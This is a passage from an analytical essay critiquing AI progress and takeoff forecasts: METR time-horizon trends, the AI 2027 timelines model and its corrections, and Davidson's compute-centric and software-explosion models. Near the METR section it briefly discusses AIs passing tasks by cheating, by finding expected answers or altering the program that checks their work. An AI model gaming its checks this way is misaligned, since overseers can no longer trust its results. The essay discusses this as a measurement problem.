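| Highest staff estimates of their own speed in informal Slack polls | October 2026 | 12 times |
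| Pace of improvement in Claude, compared with the period before October 2025 | October 2026 | 1.9 times |

The figures measure different things, since progress depends on compute as well as on people's output, and Anthropic thinks the first two overstate the gain. But the comparison is a reason for caution about multipliers based on what researchers believe. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 depends on surveys of researchers who were imagining AIs that did not exist. METR (2026) had already recommended, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, that the company use larger samples and different wording in its surveys, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

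METR's estimate also has weaknesses. The benchmarks in the index use easily checked tasks, on which AI has improved most, so the real acceleration may be smaller. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make a return to normal look like a speed-up. And most readers cannot check the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

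During the period the study covers, people still made the most important contributions to training new models. METR saw signs that AIs working alone might soon contribute more. If they do, the speed-up from AI assistance will be a poor guide to the next multiplier, because it reflects only the time saved on work that researchers chose, and an AI working alone must also choose its work well.

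## How forecasters decide that a level has been reached

A forecast that starts from an automated coder needs a date for the coder's arrival. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, say that the coder has arrived when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Companies will probably never have to make that choice, and nobody can plot progress towards it. Forecasters therefore follow a quantity they can measure, usually METR's time horizon, and decide what horizon an AI would need to replace the engineers.

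### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the best AI had an 80% time horizon of one hour at the start of 2026 (a round number for illustration). A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the horizon must double about 7.4 times to reach one month. In METR's trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months for most of its history, and closer to every four months more recently. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one month after about 29.5 months, in June 2028.

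| Horizon required | Working hours | Doublings from one hour | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 7.4 | June 2028 | April 2030 |
| One year | 2,000 | 11.0 | August 2029 | May 2032 |
| Three years | 6,000 | 12.6 | March 2030 | April 2033 |

Raising the requirement from one month to three years delays the coder's predicted arrival by 21 months at the faster pace and by three years at the slower one. The doubling time affects the date about as much, but METR can measure it, while nobody can measure the requirement until an AI has replaced a company's programmers.

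Forecasters' requirements have differed by much more than the table shows. In the timelines forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, Eli Lifland set the requirement at ten years and his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. That 80-fold difference equals about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

Lifland set the requirement at ten years, though few programming tasks take anyone that long, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and he expected an AI to need a very long horizon on tidy tasks before it could handle untidy ones. His requirement therefore combines a guess about how hard the job is with a guess about how much the benchmark overstates AI's ability.

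### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that timelines forecast. His main target was the shape of the curve. The forecasters started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of four and a half months. They gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

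4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite in under four years, regardless of its starting value or the horizon the coder needs. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the forecasters' program from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common date for the coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

This curve also makes the requirement matter less. In the example that starts from one hour, suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The horizon reaches one month after 22 months, three years after 29 months, and infinity after 40. The choice between one month and three years now changes the date by less than eight months instead of 21. A forecaster who uses such a curve in effect replaces a judgement about the requirement with one about the 10%, which the original forecast treated as certain.

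According to titotal, METR's trend could not justify the curve because it then consisted of only 11 models. He fitted two three-parameter curves to the trend, and they matched the past about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also objected that the forecast counted some acceleration twice, because it separately assumed that AI would speed up research. With that assumption, even the curve labelled "exponential" bent upwards.

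The forecasters preferred a second method, which was meant to start from scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores to estimate when AI would match the best human. But they had to assume where scores would level off, and when titotal estimated that level from the data instead, the curve implied that scores had already almost stopped rising. He then found that the program never used the fitted curve and relied on a range of dates that each forecaster had entered by hand.

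### What the forecasters conceded and defended

Lifland and Kokotajlo answered in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They acknowledged that a bug had made the program miscalculate AI's contribution to research before the coder arrives. Fixing it moved the median date back by about nine months. They also accepted that they had combined the parts of the second method badly and that their original case for superexponential growth was underdeveloped. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

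After all the corrections, including a few that Lifland and Kokotajlo made themselves, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo called changes of this size normal in a young field. They may be right, but the corrections moved the date further than raising the required horizon from one month to three years would if the horizon doubled every four months. The published range of dates did not allow for mistakes of this kind.

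They kept the superexponential curve and said they should have given it a probability higher than 45%. One of their arguments for it comes from METR's paper on time horizons. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. The horizon could grow exponentially until it reached a hundred years and only then start growing faster than exponentially, long after the coder had arrived. Lifland and Kokotajlo accept that something like this is conceivable, but they think an earlier and more gradual acceleration is more likely.

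Their other argument is that an AI mostly needs more specialised knowledge to get from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks, but mostly needs to be better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes to get from thousand-year tasks to two-thousand-year tasks. Those skills apply repeatedly within a long task and carry over to other tasks, so later doublings should need less progress than earlier ones.

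titotal's best objection to this is a calculation. Under the original settings, the horizon grows from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks. The forecast counts AI's help with research separately, so ordinary human-led research would have to produce this jump in less time than developers usually need to train a new model. If Ord is right that the time for one cycle of improvement has a minimum, the horizon would have to rise in large and infrequent steps, and the smooth curve would fail before it reached infinity.

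Lifland estimated how much easier the doublings get by comparing tasks he knew from experience. He compared the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks, and judged that each doubling should take 0.93 times as much progress as the last. For steps from weeks to years, he put the ratio at 0.7. If the first doubling took four months and progress were steady, the horizon would become infinite after 57 months at a constant ratio of 0.93, or after 13 months at 0.7. He settled on a median of 0.92 for the new model, partly because 0.7 fitted past horizons poorly, and he called the estimate highly uncertain.

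The two forecasters replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They think a longer horizon makes the next doubling easier, so a much weaker AI would be further back on the same curve. This answers the objection as far as the theory goes, but users of the program still had to know to change both numbers.

They also disagreed with titotal about what a weak model is good for. titotal thought people should not base important decisions on a model with neither strong theory nor a good record on existing data, and advised them to make plans that would work under great uncertainty. Lifland answered that some decisions depend on a date anyway. Someone who enrols in law school, for example, is assuming that legal careers will last, even if she has made no explicit forecast. He would rather start from a flawed model and adjust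 it than rely on intuition alone. His argument is strongest when users can see which inputs are guesses, but the dates typed into the second method were hard for an ordinary reader to spot.

The December 2025 model addressed several of the criticisms. It treats the ease of later doublings as uncertain and allows for research getting harder. With median settings, it forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the old superexponential forecast. The AI Futures Project attributed about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller boost from AI before the coder arrives, and about one year each to changed parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and limited compute for experiments.

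### How much of the date is a judgement

By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that they had added data on newer models and switched to METR's revised task suite. Kokotajlo had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

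The simple calculation shows roughly how much the last two changes matter. Starting from a one-hour horizon, reaching three years of work takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, and reaching one year of work takes 44 months at four months per doubling. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine months of the 25-month difference, depending on which change is applied first. So a quarter to a third of the shift comes from a new opinion about what the job requires. The actual model includes other factors, and Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, so the shares in that model will differ.

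Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The model's measured horizon was also among the new data that supported a faster trend, so the same model moved the forecast date in two ways. This can be reasonable if an AI proves more useful than its horizon suggests, because a given horizon then indicates a more useful AI than the forecaster had thought. But it can easily become double counting, since one good release both makes the trend look faster and impresses the user.

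In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called the time-horizon method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They came to prefer a method based on uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they subtracted 1 and extrapolated the remainder. If uplift goes from 1.5 to 2 to 3 to 5, the part due to AI goes from 0.5 to 1 to 2 to 4, which is three doublings.

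Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what the company cares about, but it still needs a threshold and is harder to measure. Suppose an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 10. If uplift today is 2, the part due to AI must double 3.2 times, but if uplift is already 4, that part must double only 1.6 times. Both starting values are within the range that technical staff reported in the surveys by METR and Anthropic. Revenue, the third trend the forecasters tried, is easy to measure, but someone must still decide how much money an automated coder would earn.

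The largest forecast revision of 2026 came on 10 November, five days after METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029.

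This change came from METR's study and had little to do with a measured time horizon. The study's central estimates imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues compared this with the speed-ups in the *AI 2027* scenario and found that reality was five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR's wider range allows for a speed-up factor from 1.2 to 2.6, even if AI caused exactly 80% of the acceleration.

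Other forecasters read the same study differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also thought people were overreacting to one report after ignoring earlier signs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If informed observers could disagree so much about the present speed-up, a forecast that extrapolates from it starts from a very uncertain estimate.

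### What METR's tasks can measure

METR gives a set of tasks to skilled people and defines each task's length as the average time taken by those who succeed. AIs then attempt the same tasks. For each AI, METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The AI's 50% horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

The procedure works best when the suite contains many tasks on both sides of that crossing. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR 2026). Most of the new values were within the old margins of error. But in its *February 2026 progress report*, METR said the best AIs could already do nearly all of the enlarged suite. According to Ord, METR says this version cannot estimate horizons beyond 16 hours. Kokotajlo's requirement of one year is 125 times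 as long, so a forecaster who uses it must extend the trend seven doublings beyond what the suite can measure.

Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to do them. Timing three successful attempts at a one-year task would take three years of skilled labour, plus the time spent on failed attempts. METR also says in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that some results may come long after a model's release and that it may skip some models entirely.

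The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people, or none, had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Source of error | Effect on the measurement | Effect on the date of a one-year horizon, at about 4 months per doubling |
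|---|---|---|
| Counting failed human attempts | Horizons 28–47% longer | 1 to 2 months earlier |
| Human times all wrong by the typical gap between two people | Horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter | 5 months earlier or later |
| Doubling time wrong by 10% | 3.6 or 4.4 months per doubling | 4 months earlier or later |

These errors are small compared with the disagreement over the requirement. The analysis could not test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they should, because skilled people finish sooner, and the true horizon might be growing faster than METR's figures show.

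Equal multiples of the time horizon also need not be equal gains in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for the AIs as tasks that take thirty. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may explain some of the rapid early growth in horizons.

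Outside that stretch, Fithian found that difficulty rose by about the same amount with each doubling. This is not evidence that doublings get easier as tasks get longer, but it does not refute the idea, because Lifland expects a substantial effect only for tasks that take somewhere between weeks and months, far longer than those in the data.

METR must also decide whether to count a task passed by cheating as a success or a failure. An AI might cheat by finding the expected answers or by altering the program that checks its work. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours when cheating counts as success. On METR's type of curve, it passes 67% of four-hour tasks. If a quarter of its successes at every length come from cheating, it passes only 50% of four-hour tasks honestly, so its 50% horizon is four hours when cheating counts as failure. The choice of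 rule can therefore change the measured horizon by one doubling, which is four months of progress on the recent trend. Neither rule is obviously right, because an AI that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

### Long tasks and difficult judgements

A harder problem is that a long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee that an AI can do the job. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would show only that the AI can do the kinds of task in the suite at any length, not that it is as intelligent as a person. The suite doesn't test whether an AI can keep learning as it works, learn from a few examples, or have original ideas, so the AI might still lack these abilities.

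An AI can have an infinite horizon without being perfectly reliable. For example, one that succeeds at 85% of tasks at every length has an infinite 80% horizon. So although an AI that can do everything people do would have an infinite horizon, as METR's paper argued, the converse may not hold.

A trend in METR's time horizons is better evidence about an automated coder than about a superhuman researcher. Much of the coder's work resembles METR's tasks, since a computer can often check whether a program works. The researcher also has to decide which programs are worth writing.

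METR's newest results give some evidence on this difference. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a new round of tests on 20 November 2026 and said that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked AIs to design new tests for AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

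Designing a useful test is similar to an AI researcher's daily work, so the first result is evidence against the idea that models with long time horizons on coding tasks already have good research judgement. But it covers only current models and doesn't show how quickly models are improving. METR could measure that by giving each new generation the same assignment, if its staff judge them all by the same standards.

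Data from inside AI companies raise a similar doubt about coding and research work in general. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the tasks AIs could handle in real research were much shorter than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than either would predict. Naam thinks this is because benchmarks tend to use tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, and he notes that METR has been working on the problem.

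If Naam is right, forecasters should require a longer horizon on METR's tasks, as Lifland originally did. If the gap keeps widening, no fixed requirement will be enough, because each new doubling of the horizon on the benchmark will bring a smaller improvement at work. But the internal data have their own bias, because staff choose which tasks to give an AI and may give it harder and vaguer ones as it improves. Its success rate could then stay flat while it became much more useful. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration that changed the November forecast.

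### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made many dated predictions, and in February 2026 two of its co-writers checked the early ones in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July, with more data, the figure looked more like 75%.

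The figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Grouping the predictions by category gave a result between 58% and 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the grouped figure.

In the scenario, takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence lasts through 2027. If progress from April 2025 onward continued at 65% of the predicted pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029; at 75%, it would last from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, before allowing for any help from AI, so they did not simply adopt these dates.

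*AI 2027* described a fast future that its authors considered plausible, but none of them had the scenario's dates as a median. A grade of 65%, which reflects progress somewhat slower than it described, could therefore match what they expected. A perfect grade would have meant that events were running ahead of their median forecasts.

The grade is good evidence about the pace of AI progress in 2025. If benchmark scores and revenue had stalled that year, a coder in 2027 would have become very unlikely. But the grade is much weaker evidence for one account of the future over another, because many models gave similar forecasts for 2025. Only one of titotal's two curves reaches infinity by 2030, but both fitted the past, and a forecaster using either would have earned a similar grade for the following few months.

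The grade barely tests the forecast for levels after the coder. The scenario's fast takeoff depends on progress multipliers of 25 and far higher, and nothing that happened in 2025 required a multiplier close to that. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether an excellent coder soon becomes an excellent researcher.

The five-month lead that Lifland and colleagues reported in November comes closer to testing takeoff, because it compares AI's effect on research with the effect that the scenario assumed. But the comparison covers only one company and uses a speed-up that METR could estimate only roughly. Events were behind the scenario on the measures Lifland and colleagues graded, but ahead on this one. These results could both be true if AI has been speeding up research more than they expected from its benchmark scores. Or METR's central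 estimate may be too high.

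## What must hold before a model's result can be trusted

Nobody can check a takeoff model against a takeoff yet, so its users have to judge it by its premises and the few parts they can test now. Davidson's 2023 model is a useful case because it combines the two methods, using growth equations to estimate the time between two capability levels. Critics have examined both its code and its arguments.

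### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson described the model in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined his levels by the share of all cognitive work, weighted by its economic value in 2020, that AI could readily automate. "Readily" means that firms would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. There must also be enough chips to run all the AIs the work requires. Takeoff starts at 20%, when AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, and ends at 100%.

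The model assumes that, with enough compute, developers could have used 2020 algorithms to train an AI that could do all cognitive work. Davidson's best guess was that this would take 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 300 billion times as many as the largest training run at the time. Better algorithms reduce the number. He guessed that automating 20% of the work would take a ten-thousandth as many, or 10^32. I will call the ratio between these two requirements the gap. It determines how much AI has to improve during takeoff.

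The evidence for its size was weak, as Davidson said, and pointed in several directions:

| Evidence | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| AI was still far from doing 20% of the work | Less than about a billion-fold |
| GPT-3 took 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and two more gains of that size might be enough | About 100,000-fold |
| People with larger brains score slightly higher on IQ tests | About 100-fold |
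| The hardest work may require training on tasks that last months, not seconds | More than 100,000-fold |

Davidson thought that anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

Developers can cross the gap by spending more on compute, buying better chips and improving their algorithms. In a simple calculation, these together raised effective compute about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold gap took eight years to cross. The full model adds delays and bottlenecks, which lengthened takeoff to 12 years, and then help from AI, which shortened it to five. If AI can do half of the tasks in research, for example, output at least doubles, because people can concentrate on the other half. Tadepalli's formula, with σ at two-thirds, limits the increase to eightfold. The model also assumes that investors "wake up" and spend much more once AI can automate 6% of cognitive work.

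Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The median takeoff lasted about three years, and 80% of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His own estimate also allowed for sudden breakthroughs and for delays that the model omits. It had the same median but a wider range, from about four months to 20 years. Such adjustments help only if the model is roughly right to begin with.

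### When harder tasks make easy ones easier

Suppose a forecaster decides that automating the hardest cognitive work will take a thousand times as much compute as she had thought, but keeps her estimate for the easiest fifth. She raises the requirement for full automation to 10^39 and the gap between the 20% and full-automation requirements to a factor of ten million, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10^32. The model now predicts that AI will reach 6% automation about two and a half years earlier than before, even though she has learned nothing about easy tasks.

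This happens because the code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and uses steps of that size to place every other level. The 5% level, for instance, is always two and a half steps below the 20% level. A wider gap makes each step longer, so the levels below 20% move down.

| Share of cognitive work | Operations needed, original guess | Operations needed, after her change |
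|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Reaching the 5% level now takes about a twelfth as much compute as before. AI also reaches the 6% level sooner, so investors take notice sooner.

Davidson's defence is that tasks bunched together above 20% are probably also bunched together below it. This is a reasonable empirical assumption, but few users of the model would notice that they had accepted it. The code also conflicts with his expectation that the distance from 1% to 20% is at least roughly as large as the distance from 20% to 100%. It makes the whole distance below 20% only half the distance from 20% to 100%.

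A critic rewrote this part of the code so that the early levels depend only on the 20% level. With that rewrite, the forecaster's change does not affect the date of 6% automation, and takeoff lasts 11 years instead of 8.6. The two versions differ more if a single clever trick can take AI from doing 20% of the work to doing 100%. In the original code, the gap is then 1, so every level needs the same 10^32 operations. AI is useless until it reaches that number, investors wake up three years later, and full automation arrives only about a year earlier than in the best-guess forecast. In the rewritten code, AI still does some work before the trick, and full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier.

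The rewritten code isn't obviously better, since information about hard tasks never affects its estimates for easy ones. But neither Davidson's data nor his economic theory favours one version over the other, and the choice changes the forecast date by years.

### Does a slower takeoff mean an earlier finish?

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson also drew broader lessons from the model that he thought would apply even for people who reject its focus on compute. One was that, if the difficulty of full automation stays the same, a slower takeoff means full automation arrives earlier.

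In the model, if full automation still takes 10^36 operations but the gap widens from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of a million, AI can do 20% of the work after 10^30 operations instead of 10^32. It then starts to help with research and attract money earlier, so developers reach 10^36 sooner, although the period between the two levels is longer.

Outside the model, a forecaster can't widen the gap and hold everything else fixed. She changes her estimate of the gap because she has learned something, which may also change her other estimates. For example, if two students are equally able, the one who studies longer will probably get the better mark. But if you hear that a student has been studying all night, you may reasonably expect a worse mark, because struggling students often do that.

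Similarly, a forecaster might expect a slower takeoff after learning that some tasks are very hard to automate. She should then also consider whether those tasks will hold up the rest of research, and whether firms will pay for AIs that need a lot of compute to run. The critic tried a set of inputs like this in Davidson's original code. He widened the gap to ten million, made research tasks harder to substitute for one another, and removed the option of offsetting a smaller training run by letting the AI think longer. Full automation then came later, even though its training requirement had not changed. With the new substitution value, automating half the tasks can raise research output at most 3.5-fold, instead of eightfold.

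I think Davidson's mechanism is sound, since useful AI that arrives early should speed up what follows. But the model doesn't establish that slow takeoffs tend to finish early. To show this, he would have to argue that whatever slows takeoff has little effect on the other causes of delay.

A similar problem affects Davidson's claim that takeoff is unlikely to last more than ten years unless full automation is very hard. He found it difficult to get such a long takeoff from the model when he assumed that training would require a moderate amount of compute. But even under that assumption, takeoff could last decades if developers automate the easy tasks and then run short of good training data for the rest, and disappointed investors withdraw. The model can't produce this outcome because, as Davidson acknowledged, it has no variable for data. He replied that many people have never thought through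 specific slow takeoffs, so a model may still improve their estimates. It may, but these people are also the least likely to notice which possibilities are missing.

Automation may also create new kinds of work that AI can't do. Davidson suggested including these new tasks in the training requirement and making tasks less substitutable. But which tasks exist at full automation depends on when it happens, so the user needs to know that date, which the model is meant to forecast, before she can enter the requirement.

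### Reviewers on both sides

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a long set of comments on the report, calls it close to the best anyone can do with this kind of analysis. But the reviewer expected reality to differ substantially from the model. Takeoff could be much faster than forecast if a new prompting method or network design soon brought AI to full automation. If neither appeared, takeoff could be slower than forecast, because the true gap was probably larger than Davidson thought. Kannegieter gave five arguments for later dates in a review that he presented to Davidson and posted with Davidson's encouragement.

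Some later models fill in parts that earlier ones left out. Davidson's model assumes how fast investment grows before and after investors recognize AI's potential. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought that Epoch AI's GATE better represented how companies earn money from automation and spend it on more chip factories. Modeling investment this way removes one arbitrary assumption, but the added equations need parameters too.

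### Davidson and Houlden's smaller model

Two years later Davidson and Houlden built a much simpler model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, they start once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Compute stays fixed from then on. The forecast depends on four parameters:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
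|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles when AI labour doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The rule for each new doubling of software is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits.

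With the median values, the rule gives a less explosive result than the paper's title suggests. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speed-up cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. The second doubling takes 97% as long as the first. After seven or eight doublings, in less than three months, r drops below 1 and progress begins to slow. Progress is never more than about 16% faster than it was right after the eightfold speed-up. By the end of the year, software has doubled about 26 times. Davidson and Houlden would count this as a little over three years of overall AI progress, because they attribute half of recent progress to compute.

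In this median case, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump, and the feedback loop mainly delays the slowdown. The evidence for the size of the jump is therefore at least as important as the evidence for r. Davidson and Houlden had six estimates of the jump. Surveys and a simple growth equation gave 10, 15, 21 and 28, while Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated 5 for the superhuman coder and 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AIs would already have made the easiest improvements.

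For r, they started from a measurement and adjusted it five times:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Measured value for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AIs | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger hardware, where easy discoveries may remain | 1.7 |
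| Researchers make some of the easy improvements before full automation | 1.2 |

The first adjustment, a factor of two, rests on small machine-learning experiments that suggested 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. Without it, the same percentage changes afterwards would give an r of 0.6, and progress would slow from the first day. As a check, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from efficiency alone and got between 1 and 2, which they considered consistent with their median. But the check leaves out the last three adjustments, which together reduce r by 70%. If they also apply to efficiency, this estimate falls to between 0.3 and 0.6.

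The simulations gave about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. None could have produced 30 years of progress, because the furthest limit they allowed was 16 years of progress away. The paper's conclusion that progress won't be 30 times as fast for a year without a major change of paradigm therefore rests largely on an assumption about limits.

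### The dispute over detail

One reader complained that the paper contained far more statistics and formal detail than its evidence could support. He said casual readers would see 40 pages and thousands of simulations and conclude that researchers knew a good deal about the size of an intelligence explosion. He thought the paper had no real evidence about the limits of software, which determine how large the explosion can get. Another reader argued that a calculation is only as accurate as its worst input, so an honest guess might be better.

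Davidson accepted part of this criticism. He removed "exactly" from a description of the paper as forecasting how big the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork. He also conceded that some of the estimates of the limits were especially untrustworthy, because he got them by asking relevant experts to guess.

But he denied that the detail made the forecast worse. The model has four inputs and a few lines of code, and most of the paper examines each input from several angles. The simulations show what his ranges imply without adding assumptions about how AI works, and other people can run them with their own ranges. He also thought there was some evidence about the limits. People seem to learn with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the computation this AI would need for training, so there is probably room to improve. But ten years of progress would require roughly a ten-billion-fold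 gain in efficiency, which is very large by historical standards, so returns might well fall below 1 on the way.

Davidson is right that dropping the simulations would leave the same guesses and make their consequences harder to see. The complaint that the inputs are guesses is strongest for the limits. A reader can dispute each step from 1.4 to 1.2, but there is little to examine in a guess that better learning algorithms would bring a gain of 3 to 30 times. Writing more about such a guess doesn't make it more reliable, and the final percentages look the same whether their inputs came from data or from a conversation.

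### Five questions to ask of a model

No single source asks all five of the following questions. They bring together objections that different people have raised.

1. **Does the quantity in the model track the ability at issue?** Ord's distinction between more efficient AI and more intelligent AI supports this question, as does the reviewer's criticism of the evidence for Davidson's gap.
2. **Do the data cover the regime that the model describes?** This is the Lucas critique, and the critic who examined Davidson's code applied a version of it to his suggestion for handling new kinds of work.
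3. **Does the result survive another functional form, meaning a different but equally reasonable equation?** Ord and titotal both showed how much can depend on the shape of a curve, and so did the critic who rewrote Davidson's code.
4. **Can anyone measure the parameters separately?** The critic's objection to changing one input at a time supports this question, and Davidson and Houlden discuss a related problem in an appendix.
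5. **Would the model have predicted earlier changes?** The reviewer asked Davidson for such a test, and Hanson had tried one on his growth modes.

### Compute, copies and ability

Davidson's 2023 model measures effective compute and converts it into a share of tasks. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected that much of the evidence for the conversion concerned the range of skill within one task, such as the extra compute AI needed to go from beginner to world champion at Go. The compute gap in the model depends on how much harder the hardest economically useful task is than the easiest. The reviewer added that several of Davidson's estimates were lower limits, which it makes no sense to average. If one line of evidence implies at least a 100-fold gap and another at least a 10,000-fold gap, the gap is at least 10,000-fold.

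Even a perfect conversion would give only the total share of work. Davidson said his framework could estimate when AI might add $10 trillion to annual output, but not when it would become superhuman at persuasion or aware of its own situation. Both would matter a great deal to anyone trying to control the AI.

Davidson and Houlden treat a gain in ability as equivalent to having more copies of the AI. If a smarter AI speeds up research as much as twice as many copies of the old one would, they count software as having doubled. This works for modest gains, but a qualitative change in performance isn't equivalent to any number of copies, so there is no value to enter in the model. The model may still forecast the total amount of AI labour reasonably well, but it can't predict when AI will begin to do a new kind of work, and Davidson and Houlden don't claim that it can.

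### Forecasting from 1750

The reviewer compared Davidson's project to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750, without knowing about electricity, aircraft, computers or nuclear weapons. Someone in 1750 might have guessed that machines would make the economy grow much faster without being able to imagine an aircraft, but would have had almost no chance of predicting nuclear weapons from data on economic output. The reviewer still thought the exercise worthwhile because it gives people a baseline to criticise and compare with events.

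To estimate how fast spending on AI might rise once investors recognise its potential, Davidson looked at data on wartime munitions production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. These are sensible precedents for a rapid rise in spending on one industry, but not for research in which AI does much of the work.

Davidson and Houlden's model describes conditions less like those its data came from, because their measurement of r comes from people whose compute was growing. Two of their adjustments account for this, but they chose the size of each by judgement, and their range for r allows both progress that soon fizzles out and a sharp acceleration.

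### Changing the equations

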